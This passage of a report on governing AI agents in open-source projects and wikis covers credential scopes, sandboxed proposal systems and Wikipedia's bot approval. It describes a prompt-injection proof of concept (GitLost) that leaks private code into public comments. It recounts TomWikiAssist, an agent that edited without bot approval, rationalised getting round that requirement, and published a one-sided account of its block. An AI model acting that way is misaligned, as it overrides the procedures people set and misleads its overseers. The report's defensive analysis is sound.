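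Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight would work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case. LLVM did something similar on a small scale before allowing the Bazel-fixer bot. The procedure suits an agent that will do the same job for years, but for a stranger's agent that sends one pull request, assembling the evidence would take longer than reviewing the code.

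### Remedies and what they give up

Projects can stop requiring approval for actions such as labels and private drafts, which leaves people more attention for releases. Errors in those actions then go through until somebody notices them. Reducing approvals may also have a limited effect, because even early in a session the testers in the experiment missed about five in six dangerous commands. An automated check could sort the requests first, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The human testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so adding a hurried reviewer to a good automated check may achieve very little.

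People can also approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That doesn't prove they catch more danger, since people also reject plans because they have changed their minds. But people can disagree with a plan, whereas a single command makes sense only as part of a larger job. In a code project, discussing a change before anyone writes it can also save maintainers from reviewing a patch they never wanted. A person who approves only the plan gives up control over how the agent carries it out. After approval, the agent may misunderstand the plan or read a page containing a prompt injection. A project that approves plans still needs a separate check before actions such as publishing a release.

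Checking a random sample works best for actions that are numerous and easy to undo. If an agent has labelled 200 issues, a volunteer can estimate the error rate by closely checking 20 of them, a tenth of the work. If 20 of the 200 labels are wrong, she has only about an 11% chance of finding no errors, provided she recognises every wrong label she sees. But most of the wrong labels will be outside her sample, so if she finds errors, she has to extend the check or undo the whole batch. Sampling is a poor way to protect releases, where one missed fault can do most of the harm.

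A project can also test its reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers with cases known to be wrong. An operator could roughly estimate her own catch rate by having a colleague plant a few errors in a private draft. Planting faulty pull requests in a volunteer project without the maintainers' consent would waste their time, which the test is supposed to protect.

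Limits on open submissions, such as Homebrew's, cap the amount of work waiting for review. If the 12 daily pull requests in the earlier example came from three people, a limit of one open request each would keep the queue at three. If 12 strangers sent one each, the limit would make no difference. The typical author in Raskin and colleagues' count of slop had sent only one. A project-wide limit would always work, but honest newcomers would have to compete for places with whoever submits fastest. Limits also slow the most productive careful contributors.

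Required automated tests can stop broken code before it reaches a person. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source agent project with around 150 open pull requests at the time, uses them. Tests must cover 80% of its backend code, and GitHub blocks a merge until the required checks pass. An agent that comes back a few minutes later finds the merge blocked and writes the missing tests. The pull request template also includes a request for a test plan, worded to prompt agents to start the program and try the change.

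Nicholas Tindle, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer, says the project now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get working ones that don't fit its plans. This is one maintainer's impression, without figures, but it is consistent with the limits of testing. Tests can show that a feature runs, but a person still has to decide whether the project wants it. Test coverage is also a crude measure, because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is correct. More thorough automation costs money. AutoGPT's full testing system uses eight agents for each pull request, and the project runs it only on very small or very large ones. Wikis have less to gain from tests, because no program can run an article to check whether it is true.

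AutoGPT also requires a step that is difficult for agents. Contributors must sign a contributor agreement, a legal document about the rights to their code. To sign it, they have to log in to GitHub through a browser on a separate site. If the agreement is still unsigned after a week, the project closes the pull request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it. This removes abandoned agents' pull requests from the queue without taking much of a maintainer's time. The project also loses some honest contributors who don't want to sign a legal document for a one-line fix.

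A signature shows that a person was probably present, but not that they read the code. Agents are bad at signing partly because people are reluctant to let them use a browser logged in to GitHub with broad access, so a less cautious operator could let the agent sign. GitHub suggests that a checkbox accepting a code of conduct could serve the same purpose, but this seems doubtful because an agent that can fill in a template can also tick a box.

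Maintainers can also decline to review outside code, as lazygit and PocketBase do. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports instead. Tindle thinks a maintainer may reasonably close a pull request and write the fix himself, because merging a stranger's model output means maintaining it forever. When AutoGPT's maintainers do this, they sometimes credit the contributor as a co-author. The contributor's problem is fixed and her effort is acknowledged, but she misses the review that might have taught her how the project works.

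## Limiting what an agent's credentials can do

Even if reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes, its operator can limit which mistakes it can make. For example, an agent that can't publish releases can't publish a faulty one, even when a tired reviewer misses the fault. The operator sets these limits by choosing the tools in the agent's harness and the credentials those tools use. When a project installs an agent itself, the project's maintainers can set the same limits.

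### Libera.Chat's rule

Libera.Chat assumes that a model may take any action its software allows, whatever its prompt contains. It adopted this rule by a unanimous vote in May 2026. Before that, it had only informally asked people to make sure that nobody talked to a language model without knowing it. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) gives the full text of the policy.

The policy's example is joining channels without permission. If an operator tells her agent to stay in one channel but leaves it a command for joining others, the agent counts under the policy as able to join any channel, and staff may refuse access to agents that are this easy to misconfigure.

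An instruction changes how likely an action is, and the operator has no good way to measure that likelihood. An agent with a 3% chance each day of joining a channel it shouldn't would still go 100 days without doing so about one time in 20. A clean record is also weak evidence of what the agent will do after a change of model or after it reads a prompt injection. Injected text and the operator's instructions both reach the model as text, so one can override the other. But whatever the model reads, it can't use a command that the harness doesn't have.

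Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer could do this, if its supposed operator's account is true. Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites this ability as a reason to keep such software off the network, because staff can't be confident that it will stay correctly configured. The policy is broadly incompatible with any agent software that lets a model act without a human starting the action.

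Judging an agent by what its credentials let it do gives an upper limit on the damage it could cause, which an operator needs to know before handing over a credential. This measure is less useful for comparing agents, because it doesn't distinguish careful ones from careless ones. A coding agent that can run any program on a computer can do almost anything there, so most coding agents would be rated equally dangerous. Instructions do prevent many ordinary mistakes, and operators should still include them. The measure suits a chat network particularly well because the staff can't see an agent's prompt.

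At the July 2026 meeting, Libera.Chat considered naming OpenClaw and Hermes in the policy because people kept connecting both, but decided against it. Participants believed that agents and their operators tend to conclude that the policy doesn't apply to them if they don't find themselves in a list of examples. They chose to clarify the FAQ first and return to the policy in January 2027.

The network has since built part of the rule into its software. According to *New And Upcoming Features*, by She, a bot can now mark itself as a bot, and a channel can refuse entry to marked bots that nobody has invited. A bot can't change its marking while in a channel. But the software recognises only bots that mark themselves, so an agent whose operator never sets the mark still looks like a person.

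### What a scope can restrict

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. A credential's permission scope is the set of actions and objects it covers. On GitHub, the usual credential for a program is a personal access token, a string of characters the program uses in place of its owner's password. "Classic" tokens have broad scopes, while the "fine-grained" tokens GitHub introduced in 2022 let the owner choose among many narrower permissions.

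The most basic restriction is on the kind of action, such as reading or writing. GitHub (2022) gives the example of a token that can only read issues, and not even the project's code. A credential can also be restricted to particular objects. For example, a fine-grained GitHub token can cover a single repository belonging to an organisation (an account shared by a group of people). But the token can always read every public repository, so its owner can't use it to keep an agent away from public text.

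Credentials can also expire. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes token templates with a default life of 30 days. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* lists a default limit of 366 days for fine-grained tokens in organisations, while classic tokens need not expire. Expiry ends the access of a token that was stolen or left over from a forgotten experiment, but it doesn't restrain an agent while the token is valid.

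A limit on the number of actions reduces the trouble a runaway agent can cause. On the German wiki, a limit of 100 new pages a day for all of OpenAI's agents together would have let the moderator delete the pages as fast as they appeared. A limit on each agent might not have helped, because the operator could have run more agents.

An operator can also use a firewall to limit an agent to a short list of permitted websites. This stops the agent from reaching a stranger's wiki or sending private files to an unknown address. The restriction hinders some agents much more than others. An agent that fixes code may need only the repository and a few sites that host software libraries, but one that checks Wikipedia's citations has to open whatever sources the editors cited.

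### How the limits combine

An agent can do only what its account's rights, its credential's scope and the object's protection all allow. Written with the symbol ∩, which means "the actions that appear in both sets", this is

possible actions = account's rights ∩ credential's scope ∩ what the object's protection permits

The harness can further limit what an agent can do with a credential by giving it only certain tools. This works less well if one of those tools can run any command, because the agent can then use the credential directly.

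According to GitHub, a token can do only what its owner can do, and its scope can limit it further. For example, a token whose scope includes administering an organisation gives no administrative access if its owner isn't one of the organisation's owners.

When a project has a rule about one part of its work, it can protect that part directly. Code repositories have branches, which are separate lines of development, and maintainers usually protect the main one. GitHub can then refuse any change to it that hasn't gone through a pull request and an approving review. If a maintainer gives his agent a token that can write code, the agent can change a test branch but can't directly change the main one. This protection fails if the agent can switch it off. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes a system for running agents safely, therefore includes the tools for changing branch protection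 and deleting a repository among those to withhold from an agent.

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, combines limits similarly. An editor can create a bot password, which is a separate login for a program, and select the "grants" it may use, such as those for editing existing pages, uploading files or sending email to other users. She can also restrict the login to certain internet addresses. If she uses somebody else's program, a system called OAuth lets her approve a list of grants without giving the program her password. A grant passes on only rights that the account already has, so a deletion grant would let an administrator's agent delete pages but not an ordinary editor's agent.

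An action is possible only if every limit allows it, so tightening any one limit is enough to prevent it. An administrator who wants help with spelling corrections could untick all the grants except editing, or run the agent from a second account with no administrative rights. The second account protects her better from her own mistakes, because ticking an administrative grant there by accident has no effect.

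### Separating proposals from changes

Agents in shared projects constantly read text by strangers, some of whom may want to mislead them. Even a narrow credential could be misused if the agent holds it while reading this text. The operator can avoid this by splitting the work between two components. One reads the text and writes a proposal but can't change anything, and the other, which has narrow rights, checks the proposal and applies it.

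GitHub Agentic Workflows works this way. It runs agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as testing code. In *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub says it designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. This assumption is close to Libera.Chat's rule, but here the people who build the harness apply it.

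A maintainer describes the task in ordinary language and lists the kinds of change the agent may request. When someone opens an issue, the system cleans up its text before the agent sees it, for instance by removing links to sites the maintainer hasn't approved. The agent then runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the computer, with permission to read the repository but not write to it. To post a comment, the agent records a request.

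After the agent finishes, a second AI checks whether its requests contain leaked passwords or malicious code. This second AI has no write access either, and can only pass or reject the requests. Filters with fixed rules then discard any kind of request the maintainer hasn't allowed, limit the number of each allowed kind, and remove unwanted content such as web addresses. Finally, a separate job with write permission carries out the remaining requests.

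GitHub also keeps passwords and tokens away from the agent, so no one can trick it into revealing them. Even the credential for the language model stays outside the container, in a proxy that forwards the agent's requests. The system records network traffic, requests to the model and uses of tools so that people can reconstruct what happened if the agent misbehaves.

The split gives much firmer protection against some mistakes than others. A filter can reliably stop an agent from opening a fourth pull request when the limit is three, but it can't check whether the agent was right to call something a bug. The second AI can consider meaning, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent with a different prompt, so the same text may fool both. Even then, the requests still have to pass the fixed filters.

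None of this guarantees that a person looks at the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the manual for this part of the system, warns that some requests can publish content or even merge a pull request automatically, depending on the configuration. The merging feature is experimental. Unless a maintainer turns the default off, the system lets the agent open one issue per run even when he has listed no permitted changes, so he may wrongly think the agent is read-only.

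The protection also makes agents less useful. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other programs that are awkward to provide inside a container. It says many coding agents expect full access to the computer and break in a simple container. GitHub's workaround lets the agent run the computer's own programs from a copy of the file system that the agent mostly can't change.

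Outside contributors usually prepare pull requests in a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that agents triggered by a pull request ignore forks by default. This keeps out a lot of untrusted text, but it also stops the agent from helping with pull requests from outside contributors, who cause maintainers the most work. A maintainer can choose to allow forks from a trusted organisation or from everyone.

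*Under the hood* gives no figures for how many attacks the system stops or how much useful work it prevents. The case for removing write access is strong without them, since an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. The value of the second AI is much less certain and would need testing.

### An agent that sorts issues

Suppose Jonas, a maintainer of the mapping program in the earlier example, wants an agent to read each new issue and label it "bug", "documentation" or "question". Jonas administers the repository, and his account can also write to several other projects and to his private repositories.

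The quickest option is to give the agent a classic token with every scope, which lets it do nearly everything Jonas can do through GitHub's API. Jonas would prefer a token that can only read issues and set labels, but GitHub's *REST API endpoints for labels* lists no such permission. Adding a label requires write permission for either issues or pull requests. Write permission for issues also covers commenting, opening and closing issues, and deleting labels from the project.

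Jonas can get closer to what he wants by having the agent propose a label and a separate component apply it. The agent holds no write credential. The component accepts only the three names on his list, and he limits each run to one label. It rejects labels that don't already exist and, by default, can label only the issue that started the run.

The table shows what the agent could do with each arrangement if it made a mistake or someone misled it.

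| Possible action | Full classic token | Fine-grained token for issues | Proposed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a wrong label on an issue | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only one of three on the new issue |
| Comment on, open or close issues | Yes | Yes | No, apart from automatic error reports |
| Rename or delete the project's labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change code | Yes, unless branch protection prevents it | No | No |
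| Change the project's settings, including branch protection | Yes | No | No |
| Read Jonas's private repositories | Yes | No | No |
| Change other projects that Jonas can write to | Yes | No | No |

With the full token, a mistaken agent might try to fix a bug it was only supposed to label, and a misled agent could copy private code into a public comment. With the issues token, the worst outcomes are a flood of comments and the loss of the labels. Deleting the "bug" label removes it from every issue that has it, and someone might have to restore hundreds of labels by hand. With the proposal system, an attacker who opens 30 misleading issues can get 30 wrong labels, all on his own issues.

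These differences also affect whether the agent needs supervision. Labels didn't need approval in the earlier test because wrong ones wasted an average of only six minutes per issue. That assumed a wrong label was the worst the agent could do. Suppose that, with a full token, there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per issue that someone misleads the agent into doing 2,000 hours' worth of damage. This adds an average of 12 minutes per issue, twice as much as all the wrong labels, even though the work looks just as routine to Jonas in both cases.

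A narrow scope can therefore justify more autonomy. Zheng and colleagues similarly write that organisations may give even a less capable system more freedom if they tightly constrain its scope. Jonas can reasonably let the agent label issues unattended overnight if it can change only labels.

Jonas still has to choose the three labels carefully, since adding a label can start another automated job. The GitHub manual suggests blocking labels that begin with "~", which projects often use as triggers. The system checks blocked names before permitted ones, so a label on both lists stays blocked. A list of permitted names is safer for an agent with only three labels, because Jonas doesn't have to think of every dangerous label.

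The narrowest permissions make the agent less helpful. It can't ask a user which version of the program crashed, or close a duplicate issue. Jonas could allow it one comment per issue, but he would have to consider what it might write. Because the agent has access only to this public repository, it has no private information to leak, but its comments could still be wrong or rude.

### Permissions that are too coarse

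The issues token shows a common weakness of scopes, which is that the service's designers decide what each permission covers. GitHub's fine-grained tokens, for instance, have a permission for a repository's contents but none for its documentation alone. An agent that needs to correct the manual can therefore also change the program, unless the maintainers keep the manual in a separate repository. Wiki grants have the same problem, because permission to edit a page covers both correcting a date and rewriting the article.

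Outside contributors have even fewer choices. According to GitHub, classic tokens are the only personal access tokens that can write to a public repository if the token's owner neither owns the repository nor belongs to the organisation that does. If Marta, the outside contributor to the mapping program, wants her agent to comment on the project's issues using a personal access token, she has to give it a classic one, which also gives it access to her own private repositories and those of any organisation she belongs to. GitHub says it intends to close this gap.

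Marta could apply the rule about combined limits by narrowing the account instead of the token. She would give the agent a separate account that owns nothing and belongs to no organisation. The token would be just as broad, but it would give access to very little. She would need to check that the site and the project allow such accounts, and make clear who runs it.

An organisation can also refuse classic tokens. This protects its repositories from its members' most powerful credentials, but it would break existing scripts used by outside collaborators, people who have access to a particular repository but aren't members of the organisation. Their personal tokens have to be classic ones. For fine-grained tokens, an organisation can require an administrator's approval, and a new token can read only public material until it is approved. Administrators can therefore ask why an agent needs a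 permission before it has it.

### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads private repositories and reports only to their owner can't make anything public. An agent that reads public issues and posts public comments has no private material to reveal. But if a single agent can do all of this, someone could mislead it into posting private material in a public comment.

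Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a proof of concept of this problem, called GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The agent ran on GitHub's own workflow system, read text from the public, had access to private repositories and could post publicly. Aident blames this combination, not the prompt injection alone. The proof of concept shows that such a leak is possible, but not how often attackers manage one.

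The case also shows how much the proposal system depends on its configuration. According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent on this system can read other repositories only if someone supplies a token with access to them. Separating read and write access doesn't help much when the leak is in a comment that the maintainer has allowed. Filters can catch passwords because they have recognisable forms, but they can't easily tell a paragraph about an unannounced feature from any other paragraph.

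An operator can break the chain by removing any one of its parts. She could take away the agent's access to private repositories, send its output to a private place, or let it read only text written by trusted people. She could also run two agents, one for private work and one for public work. The public agent then can't use the team's private discussions, which a good answer sometimes requires. If the two agents can exchange messages, the original problem returns.

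The rule about combined limits doesn't cover this, because it applies to one credential and one action at a time. An agent with two credentials can do whatever either allows, and it can carry information from one to the other. The person checking the permissions needs to ask what the agent can read, who else can write that text, and where the agent's output goes. In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for controls that would depend on whether material is public or private and on its author's role in the project.

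### Granting everything for convenience

Operators often give an agent more access than it needs. Broad tokens are tempting even to operators who understand the risk, because a missing permission stops the agent immediately, and the operator then has to find out which of GitHub's nearly 30 repository permissions it lacked. An excessive permission causes no trouble until something goes wrong, perhaps months later and perhaps in someone else's project.

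Developers at AutoGPT, the agent project with strict tests for pull requests, set up an agent to explain why automated tests had failed. The first version left another broad credential in the testing system. According to GitHub, a different agent gave the same result there without that credential. AutoGPT's Nicholas Tindle also discovered that every tool the team had tried and dropped was still authorised. The GitHub employee interviewing him found the same thing when she checked her own settings.

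Deleting old authorisations doesn't make agents less useful, since nobody is using them. An expiry date does some of this automatically, though the operator has to renew the token if the agent is still running. GitHub also lets people share a link that opens the token form with certain permissions already filled in. A project could publish one for each common kind of agent, so that a token with narrow permissions would also be the quickest to create. Operators could still add permissions, but they would have to do it deliberately.

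Defaults can help in a similar way. GitHub's workflow system gives agents read-only permissions by default, and the maintainer has to name each kind of change an agent may make. A maintainer who rushes this setup is likely to notice that the agent does too little, whereas one who rushes with a classic token ends up with an agent that can do too much.

All these limits depend on whoever runs the agent. The mapping project can inspect the agent that Jonas installs, but it can't see which tools or tokens Marta's agent has. With a stranger's agent, a project can still protect its own pages and branches and decide what rights to give the agent's account.

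## Bot approval and account groups

Projects usually control what an account may do through account groups, such as new users, bots or administrators, whose members have the same rights. On Wikipedia, an account joins some groups automatically as it gets older and makes more edits. A bot joins the bot group only after editors have discussed and tested the job it will do.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

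Many Wikipedia articles contain the tag "citation needed", and dating each tag helps editors find the oldest ones. Suppose Ines, an experienced editor, has written a program that adds the month and year to undated tags. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy sets out what she must do before running it on articles.

She can try the program on practice pages without asking anyone, as long as it makes very few edits. She then creates a separate account for it, with a name such as DateTagBot that makes clear a program is editing, and identifies herself on its user page as the operator. Next she files a public request. In it, she states exactly what the bot will do, whether a person will check its edits, how often and how fast it will run, and where other editors have agreed that they want the job done. Operators should be editors in good standing who have done similar work themselves,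 so a newcomer would struggle to get a bot approved.

A bot's tasks can be very small. According to its task list, one Wikipedia bot looks after a page where people report mistakes by the site's automatic edit filters. It fills in the name of the affected page if it's missing, corrects obvious slips such as a missing capital, and archives old reports.

The Bot Approvals Group handles Ines's request. Its members are experienced bot programmers whom the community has approved for the role, but anyone can comment on the request. The group often asks operators to publicise a request where the affected editors will see it, because agreement among a few people on a little-read page has often led to arguments later.

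A member of the group then usually authorises a short trial. DateTagBot might make 50 edits, slowly enough for people to check them, and Ines would have to review them all and repair any mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems appear. It sometimes skips the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially if it already trusts the operator. If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (an editor who can change other accounts' groups) adds DateTagBot to the bot group.

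The approval covers only that task. Ines can fix a fault in the program without asking again, but she needs a new approval before the bot can start removing dead links. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. Even good drivers need one, and it doesn't entitle them to speed.

Many bots have a stop button on their user page, which people should try first when something goes badly wrong. An administrator can block a bot that goes beyond its approved task. Editors can also ask for a bot's approval to be re-examined, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. If both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years, the approval lapses after a week's notice. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over the operator's behaviour, so complaints about that go through the site's ordinary dispute procedures.

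The policy is stricter for bots that can delete pages or block people. The operator must already be an administrator, and the wider community must want the task before the technical review begins. If the operator loses administrator rights for misconduct, the bot loses them too.

### What the bot group adds

The software relaxes some technical limits for accounts in the bot group and hides their edits from the default view of recent changes. A bot may normally make up to 20 edits a minute without special permission. At that speed, DateTagBot would add 1,200 lines an hour to the list that patrollers watch for vandalism. If everyone trusts the bot, hiding those lines saves patrollers time and makes bad edits by other accounts easier to see.

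If the bot develops a fault, the people most likely to notice bad edits don't see its mistakes. Suppose another editor changes how the tags work, and DateTagBot starts inserting its dates into the middle of sentences. Patrollers can choose to display bot edits, but they have little reason to until somebody complains. The approval process reduces this risk by testing the bot before it joins the group, while its edits are still visible. This works well for faults in the original program, but not for faults that appear later because something else on the site has changed.

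ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot, shows how editors can settle on an acceptable number of mistakes. The bot's operators can set its false-positive rate, the share of harmless edits that it wrongly treats as vandalism. During a trial in November 2010, they had it set at 0.25%. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor complained that the bot was reverting good-faith edits. Someone replied that some false positives were essentially inevitable and that the amount of vandalism the bot caught depended on the rate. Another participant found it discouraging for a user to feel "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeals process.

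A lower rate would have spared some honest editors but let more vandalism through. Editors could discuss this choice sensibly because it depended on one setting, which the operators could change for all future edits. An agent that writes articles can misread a source, leave out the main point or choose an unsuitable subject, and no comparable setting controls any of these errors.

### OpenStreetMap's approach

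OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map of the world, has no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group. The project asks people, in its code of conduct for automated edits, to describe a planned change publicly and discuss it with affected mappers before making it. If someone skips this step, other mappers can undo the changes, and the project's Data Working Group, which handles disputes and damage, can block the account.

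The code covers bulk changes that nobody checks one by one, including a find-and-replace in an ordinary map editor. It therefore applies to a person who changes 5,000 shop names without looking at them, even if they use no separate program. Wikipedia has a similar rule for people who edit like bots, which treats careless edits the same whether or not a program made them.

OpenStreetMap's system needs less work from volunteers because no committee examines each program. But whoever proposes a change also has to judge whether the discussion produced agreement, and may take silence for consent. Both projects expect a plan that others can read in advance.

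### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model and the OpenClaw software. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial technology firm, ran it and gave it an ordinary Wikipedia account with no bot approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) and The Wikipedian both date its first edits to the first week of March 2026. The agent later claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before its block, which doesn't fit that date if it was blocked soon after editors flagged it on 6 March.

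The size of the agent's contribution is also unclear. The agent described its editing as "at scale", while The Wikipedian reports that it matched the pace and volume of a human editor. It wrote new articles about Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future, and two AI safety subjects, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight. Anthropic, which made the agent's model, developed Constitutional AI as a way to train its models.

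#### The block and the complaint

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed the account first and contacted it, and the agent immediately admitted it was an AI. It added a notice to its user page stating that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

One editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger the safety features of Claude-based systems, and the agent stopped posting. Ilyas Lebleu, the administrator who soon afterward proposed the stricter guideline on AI-written text, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Blocked users can usually still write on their own discussion page, and several days later Lebleu asked on TomWikiAssist's page what the agent had been for. The agent replied at length and named its operator.

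An editor posted the string again, this time without effect. The Wikipedian reports that the same editor looked through the agent's public code and found signs that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. The agent then posted a complaint on its discussion page, accusing the editor of using a slur for robots, harassing it with the string, and attacking a private person by asking who its operator was. Because the block kept it from filing a formal complaint, it asked an uninvolved editor to consider filing one. An administrator then removed its access to the discussion page as well.

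#### The posts and the operator's part

On 12 March the agent published *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) on its blog. It accepted the block as fair but objected that editors had asked about its identity and barely mentioned its edits. The post left out the complaint the agent had filed. According to the post, Jacobs had set only a general direction and hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

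In a post the next day, *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent claimed to have known that a bot account needed formal approval before it edited autonomously. It said it had used a user account instead because it thought the requirement didn't apply to one, and it admitted that this reading also let it keep editing. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, the post shows how easily an agent can produce a plausible reason for going around a slow procedure.

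Jacobs had more influence on the posts than they suggest. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes him telling 404 Media, which broke the story in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that he "might have suggested" the agent write about its experience. He also said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the block an overreaction and objected to the attempts to disable the agent and identify him. According to the agent, he wouldn't have stopped it from editing without approval, because he believes Wikipedia should judge accounts on the quality of their edits.

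### Why approval fits such an agent badly

The Wikipedian concludes that nothing in Wikipedia's existing framework was designed to catch an agent that edits at a human pace, which is partly right. The bot policy did cover TomWikiAssist, because the policy defines bots by the absence of human decisions, not their speed, and any administrator may block an unapproved bot. Patrollers of new articles also found TomWikiAssist within days, but they recognized it by its writing style, so an agent that wrote better could have gone undetected for longer.

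The bigger difficulty is that a request from Jacobs to "add important missing material" would probably have failed. Editors would have had no list of articles to discuss, and writing an article consists almost entirely of the context-dependent changes that unsupervised bots are generally not allowed to make. Jacobs could have expected this, which would have given him a reason not to apply.

Editors also learn less from an agent's trial than from a conventional bot's. When DateTagBot makes 50 correct edits, editors know how it handles the same tag in 50 places, and Ines can explain the rule it follows. An agent's 50 edits are a sample of varied decisions. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 6% of its edits still has about a 4.5% chance of making 50 in a row without one (0.94^50). Its error rate may also change when it moves to a harder subject or its operator switches to a newer model.

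Approval could still work if the operator narrowed the job. An agent might check whether the citations in a list of 300 articles still support the text, and propose corrections on the discussion pages. Human editors could examine the list beforehand and would make the changes themselves. The approval could lapse whenever the operator changed the model. Jacobs would have found this much less useful, since he wanted the agent to find the gaps itself. Wikipedia's separate rule for mass page creation wouldn't help much either, because its informal threshold of 25 to 50 pages is far above the three articles named in the agent's post.

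### The ladder of account groups

An agent without bot approval gets the same rights as a person with the same kind of account. The table lists the main account groups on English Wikipedia, which runs on the MediaWiki software, and how an account joins each one.

| Group | How an account joins | Rights that matter for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Editing without registering | Edit unprotected pages, for up to 90 days |
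| New | Registering | Edit unprotected pages and write drafts |
| Autoconfirmed | Usually four days and ten edits | Create articles directly, rename pages, edit semi-protected pages |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | Edit pages on some of the most disputed subjects |
| Bot | Approval of a task | Edit faster, outside the default list of recent changes |
| Administrator | A decision by the community | Delete and protect pages, block users |
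| Interface administrator | A bureaucrat's decision, for existing administrators | Change scripts that run in every visitor's browser |

The bot group is hard to rank among the other account groups. It doesn't let a program delete anything, but it increases the damage the program can do by making its ordinary edits faster and harder to notice. An interface administrator can affect every reader with one bad edit, so an agent should not hold those rights for routine work.

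On GitHub, a person decides which role an account gets. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue or pull request on a public repository. If an organisation owns the repository, its administrators can also give an account one of five roles. "Read" adds little on a public project, and "triage" lets an account label and close issues. "Write" lets it change code and merge pull requests unless branch protection prevents this. "Maintain" adds control over many of the repository's settings, and "admin" includes the right to delete the repository.

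Risk usually increases most when an account moves from the triage role to the write role. Jonas, the maintainer who wanted an agent to label issues, could give it a separate account with the triage role. The account could mislabel or close an issue, but it couldn't delete the project's labels or change its code, even if the agent's token had a wider scope. GitHub also doesn't give an account more permissions as it ages, whereas on Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist needed only four days and ten edits before it could create articles without submitting them as drafts.

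### Other limits on accounts

Page protection lets administrators restrict editing of a page to autoconfirmed accounts, extended confirmed accounts or themselves. Protection works well for a few important or disputed pages, but a wiki that protected everything would shut out the newcomers it depends on.

Edit filters compare each edit with a set of conditions and can log it, warn the editor or refuse to save it. English Wikipedia added a filter for possible AI-generated text in December 2025 and another for possible AI-sourced citations in September 2026. These filters can catch a chatbot's stock phrases, but they can't check a citation against the cited book. Since September, the site's visual editor also warns people who paste in text containing traces of a chatbot. An agent doesn't get this warning if it edits through an API, the interface programs use to send requests.

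Rate limits cap how many edits an account can make in a given time, and MediaWiki sets stricter ones for new accounts. From 1 December 2026, Wikimedia's wikis also require accounts that aren't yet autoconfirmed to pass hCaptcha, a test meant to distinguish people from programs, when they edit through the API. Developers may need to update legitimate tools for newcomers, according to the announcement on Diff (2026), the Wikimedia community's blog.

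An operator with one agent can get around the test fairly easily by making the first ten edits by hand and giving the agent control after four days. At three minutes per edit, this would take half an hour for one account and 500 hours for 1,000. The test therefore has little effect on someone with a single agent, but it makes creating many agent accounts much more work, provided the agents can't pass it themselves.

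According to another Diff (2026) bulletin, administrators can now use a partial block to stop a user from creating pages in chosen namespaces while still letting the user edit existing pages there. Namespaces are the sections of a wiki, such as articles, discussion pages and templates. This block suits a contributor who keeps starting unsuitable articles but makes useful corrections. An administrator could also use it on an agent, though an unapproved bot would still need approval for its remaining edits.

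### Estimating the damage

A rough estimate of the damage from a malfunctioning account is

damage = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × harm per action

The harm can be measured in the time people lose or spend on repairs. The numbers below are for a case in which every action is harmful. All are invented except the bot's speed, which is the normal maximum in Wikipedia's policy.

| Account | Actions per minute | Minutes until stopped | Harm per action | Total damage |
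|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account | 2 | 30 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Bot | 20 | 240 | 3 minutes | 240 hours |
| Administrator | 10 | 15 | 30 minutes | 75 hours |

In this example, the bot does 80 times as much damage as the new account, although each of its edits is just as easy to repair. It edits ten times as fast, and it continues for eight times as long because its edits are missing from the default list. If the list included them and someone stopped the bot after 30 minutes, the damage would fall to 30 hours. Each of the administrator's actions does much more harm, since wrongly blocked people can't work and may not return. But blocked people complain quickly, so the table uses a shorter time before someone stops the account.

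Different assumptions could easily reverse the order of the bot and the administrator. If the bot made the same mistake on every page, an editor might be able to undo all 4,800 edits in an hour with another program. The estimate is more useful for choosing a safeguard than for predicting an exact loss. Visible edits and a stop button make sense for a bot, but withholding administrator rights from agents is the best protection against a faulty one misusing them.

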